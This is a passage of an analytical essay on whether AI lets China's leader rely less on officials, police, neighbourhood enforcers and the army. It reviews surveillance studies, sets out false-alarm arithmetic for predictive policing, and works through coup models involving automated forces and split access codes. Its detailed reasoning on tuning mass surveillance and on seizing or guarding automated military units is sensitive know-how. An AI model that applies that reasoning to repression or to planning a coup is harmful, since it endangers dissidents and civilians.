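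Beijing could reduce this risk by running more of the systems itself. The guidelines encourage national ministries to develop specialised models for their own fields. They also tell departments whose local branches report to a parent office rather than the local government to coordinate their models and data. In those fields, a ministry could see the records without going through a provincial secretary, though the leader would then depend more on the ministry. Elsewhere, the leader would need access to the provincial platforms' logs, which record what officials asked the software to do. The guidelines tell departments to audit these logs regularly, but do not tell them to send the logs to Beijing.

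## Whether AI can replace police and neighbourhood enforcers

Controlling the public takes physical work as well as office work, because someone may have to go to a person's home and stop him from leaving. Software now does much of the detection, but the case of Yang Guoliang's family, farmers in the eastern province of Jiangsu, shows what people still have to do.

### From a train ticket to a knock on the door

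In 2009 local authorities ordered the Yang family and more than 300 others off their land to make way for lakefront apartments and villas. The Yangs have petitioned higher levels of government against this ever since. The government receives records of their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, messages and phone calls, according to an Associated Press investigation, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025). More than a dozen cameras surround their house.

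The Golden Shield is a police system that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. The police keep a list of people they think may cause unrest. Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* reports, citing a local official in Sichuan, that when a petitioner on the list books a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system notifies his local police, who send officers to stop him. The system can do this without AI by matching identity numbers. AI adds cameras that recognise faces and programs that can read messages.

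| Step | What software does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Stores names and past complaints | Decide who counts as a troublemaker |
| Collecting | Gathers tickets, bookings, messages and camera footage | Visit homes to keep the records up to date |
| Alerting | Matches a booking or a face to the list | Very little |
| Deciding | Ranks the alerts | Choose whether to ignore, phone or stop the person |
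| Stopping | Can refuse a ticket or entry | Go to the home, station or hotel |
| Afterwards | Keeps watching | Persuade, promise, threaten or guard |

The Yangs have tried to reach Beijing 20 times in a few years, and masked men have often seized them before they set off. In February 2023 the system missed them and they reached the national complaints office, but police took them from their hotel two days later. The police put the cost of stopping the family's "abnormal petitioning" at about $37,000. At that rate, China could afford the $370 million needed to control 10,000 families, but controlling millions would be much harder to afford, at $37 billion per million families.

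Software can also enforce some restrictions on movement. During the pandemic, a green, yellow or red code on a person's phone could determine whether he could travel or enter public places. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest, as *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* recounts. Nobody had to visit the depositors at home, but officials still had to choose whom to block, and a code stops people only at places that check it.

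Controlling online speech also takes more labour than one might expect. Zhang, Xu and Liu, in *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?*, studied a county internet office in eastern China that was short of technology, power and staff. It relied on contractors, reports from the public and employees borrowed from other offices. Ong, Nie and Lee (2026), in *Outsourcing Surveillance*, examined over 3,000 procurement documents and found that the state had outsourced various parts of online surveillance to private companies. Local governments that lack their own censors may therefore be hiring companies to do the work.

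### What happened after the police bought AI

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide the best-known evidence that AI helps to prevent unrest. They collected 9,267 protests, demands and threats from news reports between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which public security agencies bought from companies that make facial-recognition AI. After unrest in a prefecture, its police bought more of this technology, mostly in the following quarter, and more high-resolution cameras.

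It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers therefore used weather, which can make unrest more likely but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. In prefectures where the police had accumulated more AI, the same weather led to less unrest. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals, schools and public banks made no such difference, so the result probably isn't just because places with more police AI were richer or more modern.

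This test is clever but indirect. The researchers say they "cannot directly estimate the effect" of the technology on unrest (Dizikes, 2023, *How an "AI-tocracy" emerges*). Unrest that depends on the weather may also be easier to prevent than a dispute like the Yangs', which has lasted 16 years. Beraja and colleagues also don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI.

They also found that police forces that had bought more facial-recognition AI went on to hire fewer people, and hired relatively more for skilled desk jobs. This is direct evidence that AI replaced some police. However, the average prefecture in the data hired only about 59 police a year, so if AI cut hiring by a third, that would mean about 20 fewer hires a year.

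Xu's county study covers an earlier period and found that surveillance was associated with more spending on enforcement. The first phase of the Golden Shield consisted mainly of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. About 40 prefectures had completed it by 2005, and about 280 others finished later. Xu compared how much security spending changed between 1994 and 2007 in the counties of each group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, such as one having always been richer.

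Counties with completed systems spent 11.6 percent more on police, prosecutors and courts than they otherwise would have. Controlling for each county's spending in the previous year lowers the estimate to 3.6 percent, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, and the county figures exclude that spending. Counties therefore probably spent the extra money acting on what the system found, though the accounts don't show how much of it paid for more staff.

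Xu then looked at a later programme that put street cameras into 660 pilot counties and city districts between 2008 and 2012. Using a database of 4,531 political detentions from 2006 to 2017, he found that each pilot area detained about 0.1 more activists a year than it would have without the cameras. That increase is large relative to the average of 0.13. Across all 660 areas it comes to about 60 more people a year, and the true number is probably higher because the database includes only cases that became known abroad. The result held without Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang. By 2017 the gap between pilot areas and the rest had closed, either because the police had already arrested most of the activists or because the others had learned to hide.

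Surveillance was also associated with slower growth in public goods. In counties that had completed the first phase, welfare and agricultural spending grew less than elsewhere. Combined spending on welfare, education and agriculture fell short by about 1.6 yuan for every extra yuan spent on security. In the camera pilots, there were 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than expected, while the number of schoolchildren hardly changed. Xu's explanation is that officials have to keep everyone fairly content when they can't tell which citizens are dangerous, and that arresting the dangerous ones is cheaper once they can identify them.

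This partly supports the earlier objection to selectorate theory, that a ruler can suppress organisers and still provide schools, though school provision held up better than welfare. The public goods comparison is less convincing because grain output was 4.7 percent lower in the camera pilots, and street cameras seem unlikely to have much effect on a harvest. Xu treats grain output as a measure of official support for farming, but the pilot areas may simply have been losing farmland to towns more quickly.

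The two studies can both be right about enforcers because they cover different periods. Xu's spending data end in 2007, when the new databases would have given the police more people to pursue. The contracts in the other study begin in 2013, when facial recognition could take over some of the searching.

Later research separates the effect of cameras from that of the software that analyses their pictures. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* (2026), a conference paper, used 8.2 million street-view images to map cameras in China and compared them with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cameras suppressed protest in the most heavily watched places, but only within about 200 metres, and some protests may have moved nearby. They had no reliable effect on the number of protests citywide. Cities that had bought facial recognition had fewer protests, especially if they also had many cameras.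 This is probably because police can use facial recognition to identify people and visit them before the next protest, whereas cameras alone lead people to protest elsewhere.

### The people on patrol

The political scientist Minxin Pei, whose book *The Sentinel State* is about what he calls preventive repression, thinks that accounts of Chinese surveillance give technology too much credit. He explained in China Books Review's *Minxin Pei* (2024) that the Party never wanted to repeat 1989, so it spent 30 years getting better at identifying likely threats and acting on them early. He also argues that it did this mainly with people, even though its formal police and security forces are small by the standards of some other countries.

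The Party's own organisation and the grid system, which divides neighbourhoods into small units, do much of the work. One person in each grid watches the families there and provides them with services. Pei told the China Media Project that grids and phone tracking were vital to the pandemic lockdowns. Facial recognition was not very useful, because people were indoors. He considers the pandemic only a limited test, since many people stayed at home to avoid falling ill.

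Pei concludes that other authoritarian governments that buy Chinese equipment will get better surveillance but not China's results. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), he attributes the Chinese system's strength to its combination of technology with "Leninist organizational capabilities", meaning a disciplined party that reaches into workplaces and neighbourhoods. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues make a similar argument in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), 2026). They describe a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local cadres, community police stations and informants that reached into daily life long before AI.

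They add that recorded dissent in China has kept rising as surveillance has grown. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, as they partly acknowledge, because there might have been even more protests without the surveillance. But the rise still makes it hard to believe that cameras have nearly replaced the people who deal with complaints.

Zhaowen Guo did fieldwork in Shaanxi province in 2023 for *Under Watchful Eyes* (2024) and found neighbourhood agents with titles such as grid officer, stability maintenance information officer and ideological guidance officer. Her statistical analysis found that both agents and cameras were associated with fewer protests, but only a larger number of agents made complaints less likely to turn into unrest. An agent who knows the family making a complaint can promise to raise it with the township, or warn them what will happen if they go to Beijing. A camera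 can do neither. A chatbot could say the same words, but people would have little reason to believe it.

Neighbourhood agents are not formal government employees, and in many places they lose pay for poor work. Under a typical scheme, an agent starts the month with ten points. He loses one point each for failing to visit people on the watch list, record patrols, or update information on who has moved in. He loses between two and five for failing to settle a complaint before it grows into collective action. This gives him a strong reason to prevent protests, and also to hide the ones he couldn't prevent.

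### Watching the enforcers

Agents may also skip patrols, invent visits or avoid a risky confrontation, which is the principal-agent problem again. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, argues that Chinese cities have reduced this problem with two layers of surveillance, one of the public and one of the workers who watch the public. Grid workers have to carry location-tracking phones and upload live photographs to prove that they are on patrol. Some cities also use body cameras and AI platforms that check reports.

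The study appeared in the journal *Social Forces*, according to Brown University's *Assistant Professor Han Zhang Has Two Papers Published* (2025). Zhang and his team used 51,611 government procurement contracts to measure which cities had bought each kind of surveillance, and compared this with the number of protests. Cities that monitored their grid workers digitally had a statistically significant fall in protests, according to Brown University's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance*. Each kind of surveillance reduced protests independently of the other. The summary doesn't give the size of these effects, and a contract doesn't show that anyone used the system the city bought. A city that starts tracking its grid workers may also be hiring more of them or paying them better, which could also reduce protests.

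Still, the explanation is plausible. Zhang thinks rulers like this kind of surveillance because it is cheaper and easier to introduce than mass surveillance, and the public minds it less. Feldstein expected software to report people without the hesitation a person might feel about informing on a neighbour. Closer supervision of the police gives a ruler some of that benefit, but the ruler still has to employ them.

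Tracking a worker's location doesn't show how well he works. The Diplomat (2023) described security guards at a passenger checkpoint who asked people to open their bags but did not look inside. At rush hour they stopped checking altogether, and sometimes discouraged passengers from using the scanner. A location tracker would have recorded all of them as on duty. A program that watched them through the checkpoint's cameras might catch them, but only if their managers wanted it to, and a manager who has to keep the queue moving may prefer the guards not to look.

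In Xinjiang, the computer system that police obeyed could also lead to their own arrest. Kang's article describes a young police officer there who had forced many people into camps before the system flagged him too. Dozens of colleagues and officials went to his house and stood by in silence while he embraced his pregnant wife. A civil servant who was there went along with the arrest because he was too frightened to refuse. Officers had heard that "computers cannot lie" and often obeyed the system without question.

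That is close to what a ruler would want from a machine, but Xinjiang needed far more police to get it, as Feldstein noted. Kang reports over 7,000 police outposts and nearly 100,000 officers recruited to knock on doors and collect names, fingerprints and face scans. In one week of 2017, the system flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, about one for every four new recruits, and most of those flagged were detained. Administrators still questioned people, worked out their risk scores and decided whom to detain.

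### Ten thousand false alarms

The Yangs were already on a list, but finding a troublemaker who isn't on one is much harder. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, identifies a problem that limits how much labour AI can save in this search. Like the programs that look for corruption, a program that predicts who is dangerous produces scores, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the police will act. The police will harass many innocent people if the threshold is low, and miss some of the people they are looking for if it is high.

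Suppose a city has 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are organising protests. At one threshold, the program catches 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It lists 90 organisers and 9,999 innocent people, so more than 99 percent of the people listed are innocent. The table compares this with a lower and a higher threshold, assuming an officer needs two hours to check each name.

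| Threshold | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Innocent people flagged | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (catches 99%, wrongly flags 5%) | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | about 100,000 |
| Middle (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | about 20,000 |
| High (catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 50 | 50 | 500 | 1,100 |

With the middle threshold, about 500 officers would need a full week to check the list. If the program produced a new list every week, checking would take up all their working time. The high threshold needs fewer than 30 officers, but half of the organisers remain free.

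Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments respond by swinging between the two errors. They tighten control at sensitive moments, then loosen it abruptly after provoking a backlash. Their main example is the pandemic, when local officials enforced rigid lockdowns for nearly three years. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced its broadest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The example is imperfect because people were angry about the lockdowns themselves as well as about wrong health codes, and they would still have been locked in if the codes had been perfectly accurate.

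The article also claims that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic, which is too strong. Any program must trade missed organisers against wrongly flagged innocent people, but a better one can make far fewer errors. If the program in the example caught the same 90 organisers and wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of everyone else, the list would contain about 100 innocent people, and ten officers could check it in a week. A language model could also do a first check by reading each person's messages. If it cleared 95 percent of the innocent people and kept 95 percent of the organisers, it would cut the middle list from 10,089 names to about 585. To do so, it would have to make different mistakes from the first program, which is doubtful when both rely on the same records.

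A ruler could also arrest people without checking them first. This is roughly what happened in Xinjiang. A former government engineer told Kang that officials there thought it better "to grab thousands of innocents" than to miss one criminal. But arresting 10,000 people takes more officers than checking them does, and someone then has to guard them. So a ruler who wants to save labour needs accurate predictions even if he doesn't care about arresting innocent people.

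AI is most useful when the police already know whom they want, as Anastasopoulos and Lian accept. Recognising one known face in a station is much easier than judging a million strangers. That may be why facial recognition seems to reduce protests even though predictions are often wrong. The police put organisers of past protests on a list and watch them from then on.

### What frightened people don't write

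Programs that look for dissent are also hard to train well, because they learn from people who may hide their views when they know the police are watching. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma". Using an experiment and Chinese censorship data, he found that AI that censors online posts became less accurate as existing censorship and repression increased.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a city are angry with its Party secretary. If the police are fairly lenient, 200 of them might say so online, and a program can learn to recognise such criticism from their posts. After a wave of arrests, perhaps five still say so, while the others keep quiet, use coded language or praise him. The program now has five examples of open criticism and a lot of insincere praise. If a crisis then makes hundreds of people angry enough to speak openly, they will write things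 unlike anything in the program's training data.

Yang found that the program lost more accuracy during crises, when a ruler most needs it to work. Collecting more data did not easily solve the problem, because extra posts from frightened people contain little new information. Data from freer countries did help, so Chinese censors benefit from free speech abroad.

Today's language models are trained on a vast amount of text from outside China, so this problem probably affects them less than it affected the programs Yang tested. They would recognise most criticism of the Party even if it had never appeared on a Chinese website. They are less likely to recognise the meaning of the blank placards that people held up in the protests of November 2022. A program that searches for forbidden words would not have flagged them.

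The problem is worse for a program that judges people than for one that judges posts. If a man has never said what he thinks of the leader, no foreign data will reveal it. Xu notes that governments can reduce the problem by keeping repression out of sight, so that citizens don't become too careful. But hiding repression conflicts with using surveillance to frighten people into behaving. That fear may not last either. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, compared national surveys from around two Chinese pilot projects and found that surveillance made people more obedient in everyday matters. The effect weakened over time as people grew used to surveillance and learned how much they could do without being punished.

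### Fewer enforcers or better supervised ones

So far, AI has done more to make China's enforcers productive and easy to supervise than to reduce their number. The main evidence of replacement is the fall in police hiring, which is good evidence, but regular police are only part of the workforce. If a prefecture of four million people had one grid worker for every 1,000 residents, it would have 4,000 grid workers, and hiring 20 fewer police a year would barely change the total. None of these studies counts police, contractors and neighbourhood agents together, so the total could have risen or fallen.

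Some of the technology has created jobs. *Weaving the Net* (Zhao and Douglas-Jones, 2023) reports that Shenzhen has recruited data workers since 2013 to supply its "Smart Brain" with new information every day. The University of Bonn's *Exploring Shenzhen's state gig economy* (2026) describes a digital platform that assigns small tasks to street-level workers on insecure contracts and measures their performance. These workers are easier to replace than police officers because the platform directs their work and they need little training. A city could dismiss any one of them at short notice, but it would still need others to do the work.

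Future AI could replace many more police and neighbourhood enforcers. Better models could do most of the checking, and robots might eventually do some of the work of stopping people. Persuading an angry family to accept a settlement will probably take longest to automate because it depends on a credible promise, as does the bargain with the factory owner.

The leader himself gains less from these systems than it seems. Their information goes mainly to the police bureaus and city governments that buy them, just as information from the software used to monitor cadres goes mainly to local offices. Grid workers, like tax clerks, are also outside his winning coalition, so replacing them would not shrink it.

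Policing could still affect his survival indirectly. Xu suggests that a ruler who can stop protests early has less need of soldiers to put them down, and so faces less risk of a military takeover, though he leaves this for others to test. But AI may fail to stop protests early. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iran's AI cameras did not prevent millions of people from joining protests in January 2026, and the regime survived by having armed men shoot at the protesters.

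## Whether AI can free the leader from the army

Rulers who depend on armed men, as Iran's did in January 2026, face the guardianship problem: a force strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. Gehlbach and colleagues report from two models that using soldiers against protesters makes the problem worse, because it lets the army demand concessions. AI could give a Chinese leader a force that obeys only him, or it could make his generals stronger.

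### A general's choice

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models the problem as a general's choice between loyalty and a coup. The general's army has strength A, the ruler's own guard has strength G, and an enemy of the state has strength T. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength, so the army beats the guard with probability A/(A + G). Whether or not the general takes power, he must then defeat the enemy or lose everything. Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth b, and attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c.

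Loyalty is worth b × A/(A + T).

A coup is worth A/(A + G) × A/(A + T) − c.

The table shows how AI could change his choice if b is 0.6 and c is 0.1.

| Situation | Army | Guard | Enemy | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| AI doubles the army's strength | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| AI doubles the strength of both army and guard | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
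| AI doubles the army's strength, but the enemy is much stronger | 4 | 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

A coup is worthwhile for the general if AI strengthens only the army, but not if it also strengthens the guard. The last row illustrates McMahon and Slantchev's main finding, that a serious threat makes an army more loyal, because a general who takes power during a dangerous war may soon lose it to the enemy.

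The ruler is in most danger when he and his generals disagree about the threat. If he thinks the enemy's strength is 8 but the generals know it is only 1, he will believe he can safely give the army AI, when in fact they would gain from a coup. Armies often know more about threats than rulers do, so a ruler would benefit from AI that gave him his own estimate, as long as the army didn't control what went into it.

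### Dividing the army

Rulers have usually guarded against coups by keeping rival forces, moving commanders before they gain a following, placing political officers beside them, and purging those they distrust. Iran has about 400,000 regular soldiers and a separate Revolutionary Guard of about 125,000, according to INSS, an Israeli research institute. The Guard can be smaller than the army and still make a coup very dangerous for the plotters. But if Iran kept only the Guard, the Guard could stage a coup itself. A robot force that replaced an army would create the same risk.

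Protection against coups also weakens armies. Quinlivan (1999) studied Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, and judged that the Iraqi and Syrian armies could not fight to their full potential while their leaders diverted so many resources to protecting themselves.

China divides command within each unit. In the ground forces, every unit from the company upwards has a political officer who shares responsibility with the commander, according to T2COM's *PLA Army Political Officer System Presents Vulnerabilities* (2025), a US Army report. In larger units this officer is the political commissar, who usually heads a Party committee with the commander as his deputy. The committee's five or six leading members decide all major matters together. A commander who wanted to march on Beijing would therefore have to win over or lock up his commissar, and probably several other people.

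### What officers expect of one another

McMahon and Slantchev's general can count on his whole army, but real plotters need other officers to join them. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* argues that officers join whichever side they expect to win. Davidson's claim that a tenth of an army might be enough for a coup is based on this book. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes two theories that Singh rejects. In one, a coup is a battle that the stronger side wins, and in the other, it is a kind of election among officers. Singh collected data on coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed officers in Ghana. Most said that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose, and that they put their own interests and their soldiers' safety first.

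Coup plotters bluff that most of the army is already with them, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book. Senior generals are best at this because they have the connections to control what other officers hear. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had the stronger forces, but Boris Yeltsin's side spread the story that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who lost confidence and called off their attack on parliament.

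The theory may not fit China well. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and none from China. Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology: in July 1944, German officers abandoned the plot against Hitler once they learned that he was alive, regardless of how much support the plotters claimed to have. Chinese officers may feel a similar loyalty to the Party or its leader. Sutton suggests that senior generals may succeed for a simpler reason, because they command more force.

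If Singh is right, even a fairly small automated force could decide a coup. Imagine ten units near Beijing, whose commanders will each join a coup if they expect at least six units to take part. Either all of them or none of them will join, depending on whether they all expect the coup to succeed or fail. Now suppose five units are automated. If those five obey only the leader, at most five others can join, so no commander has a reason to. If they obey a plotter, he needs only one more unit to reach six, so every commander has a reason to join.

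AI could also affect what officers believe during a coup. In Turkey in 2016 the plotters seized a television station, but President Erdogan reached the public through an aide's phone. Officers who see a leader on a phone today may wonder whether the video is real. China's army has asked suppliers for software that swaps faces in videos and for software that detects such fakes. Plotters could use face-swapping software to show the leader resigning, and the leader could use it to show generals pledging loyalty.

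### What the army has asked for

The most detailed public evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the army's requests to suppliers. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 for *China's Military AI Wish List*. They don't know which requests led to working systems, and their collection leaves out secret projects. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article based on the same research programme, also describes the weapons China displayed at a parade in September 2025.

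| What AI could do for a leader | What the army has requested or displayed | People he would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Watch officers | A tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people | Investigators who read the results |
| Replace staff analysis | Systems that forecast unrest and help plan a response | Staff who choose the data |
| Carry orders past commanders | A system to control over 80 aircraft at once | Network staff and whoever holds the access codes |
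| Fight with fewer soldiers | Uncrewed ground vehicles, drones and robot dogs | Ground crews, operators and technicians |

The tools for watching people would mainly identify those vulnerable to blackmail. One would score people by the risky websites they register on, such as gambling and loan sites, and another would search their payment records for signs of gambling. The requests often don't make clear whether the targets are soldiers or civilians. A general planning a coup may not gamble, so software that tracked which officers were meeting each other would be more useful against him.

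A leader relies on his generals' staff analysis to know how strong the enemy is and whether his own army is ready. The army wants systems that use news, social media and business data to predict political tension and unrest. These systems could give Xi his own estimate of the threat, but the army is buying them, so its staff would probably choose the data and see the results first. FPRI (2025), an American research institute, warns that subordinates already filter intelligence to suit their leaders, and that relying on AI as well could mislead Xi about a war over Taiwan. In June 2026 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, also warned that AI could reinforce users' prejudices and ignore alternatives, according to the South China Morning Post.

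Sending orders around commanders would affect the leader's safety more directly. The requested system would control its aircraft over distances of more than 200 miles. If a similar network reached Beijing, the leader could send orders to the aircraft without giving the regional commander a chance to delay them. But the orders would also bypass the commissar and the Party committee, whose role is to prevent any one person from moving a unit, so the network would protect Xi only while he was the one using it.

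Unmanned weapons may also need more people than their name suggests. If one operator replaced 80 pilots but each of the 80 aircraft still needed three people on the ground, the force would shrink only from 320 people to 241. The *Foreign Affairs* article adds that an army must train operators quickly, plan attacks and keep its drones from destroying each other, which the war in Ukraine has shown to be hard.

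The bigger change would be in when people could refuse. A soldier facing a crowd can refuse to fire, but a mechanic who fuels a drone may not know what it will do the next day, so the leader would need his routine cooperation but not his consent to the attack. This is the best reason to think that unmanned weapons could make a leader less dependent on soldiers, even if the weapons still needed large crews.

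Much of what China displayed would be little use in a coup, however. Underwater drones and the autonomous jets that accompany piloted aircraft can't hold a government building. Ground robots might be able to, and the army has asked for hardware and software for robot dogs and humanoid robots. There is no good public evidence that China has even a small armed force that one person could command without officers and technicians.

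### Humans plan and AI executes

Chinese military writers have long debated how much command to give AI. Iida (2022), writing for a Japanese defence institute, described them as expecting AI to make decisions alongside officers and unmanned systems to do most of the fighting. More recent official writing is cautious. In January 2025 PLA Daily preferred a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", arguing that AI lacks originality and that human judgment ensures accountability, according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

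That division of labour would not solve the leader's main problem. Generals do the planning, and the officers and soldiers who carry out their orders might refuse to follow them into a coup. If machines replaced only those officers and soldiers, a disloyal general would have fewer people to persuade. PLA Daily's position may not be Xi's. Officers have an interest in arguing that machines can't replace them, and an official newspaper would be unlikely to announce a plan to take power away from the army's commanders.

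Much of the army's interest in AI has little to do with coups. According to Kania (2025), Chinese strategists see AI as a chance to challenge American military dominance, especially by making better decisions in battle. Probasco and colleagues think the army also wants AI because it doesn't trust its officers' decision-making skills. Better decisions would help the army win wars, but in McMahon and Slantchev's model, skill also makes an army stronger in a coup.

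*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the American research institute NBR, suggests that China's leaders could turn to AI-assisted command to overcome disloyalty if corruption among senior officers continues. A 2026 article in the American defence magazine War on the Rocks treats the purges and the army's adoption of AI as two parts of Xi's effort to control an army whose competence he doubts. The article draws on about 57,000 PLA Daily articles on AI, command or Party control. These can show what the Party wants soldiers to read, but Xi's motives still have to be inferred.

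### An emptier high command

Xi has a stronger reason to want AI now that only one general remains beside him on the military commission. AI could do some of the work of the officers he has removed without gaining followers of its own. Fewer powerful people are also left to object. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that in August 2026 newly promoted generals led key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to fill many other senior posts. An acting commander is poorly placed to resist a system that reduces his power. If Singh is right, such a commander would also struggle to lead a coup, because other officers would be less likely to believe that the army was behind him.

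But the same vacancies make a reliable system harder to build. Experienced officers have to decide what it should do, test it, and get the navy and air force to share data. Someone also has to tell Xi when it doesn't work, and an officer who has watched his superiors disappear may report a failed test as a success. Political pressure also distorts the data the AI depends on, according to teaching notes from the Royal Australian Air Force. China's army has little combat experience, so it already had too little of some kinds of data.

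The purges don't seem to have stopped the army from buying AI, at least at first. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) counted 1,039 AI-related contract awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, but its data end before the largest purges. Most of the contracts were small, and those with a known value averaged about $256,000. An army with acting commanders can probably keep buying small systems, but joining them into one that Xi could trust with his life would be much harder.

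### Who could seize an automated force

The strongest argument against relying on automated forces is that plotters would need fewer people to take control of them. If each person the plotters approach has a 2 percent chance of reporting them, a coup that needs 50 officers has a 64 percent chance of being exposed, compared with 6 percent for one that needs three operators. To be as safe as before, the leader would have to watch the operators so closely that each approach had a 29 percent chance of exposing the plot. That might be possible with three people, but the leader would then depend on whoever was watching them.

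Someone could also gain access to the army's AI through its suppliers. McFaul and colleagues found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one AI-related contract. Of the 338 that had won two or more, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. With so many suppliers, no single one is likely to control the army's AI, but whoever connected their products would know the whole system better than any one supplier.

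The leader could split control, as the Party already does between commanders and commissars. An automated unit might move only if two people from different organisations entered their codes. He would have to check combinations of permissions as well as individual ones, as the example from Sahoo and Shenk showed. Either person could also block an order, which could be disastrous in a war.

Xi might accept that risk for a small force near the capital and leave the rest of the army under its generals. The Iranian example suggests that such a guard could be much smaller than the army and still deter a coup. He would still need his generals to fight a foreign war, and his survival would depend more on the few people who held the guard's codes.
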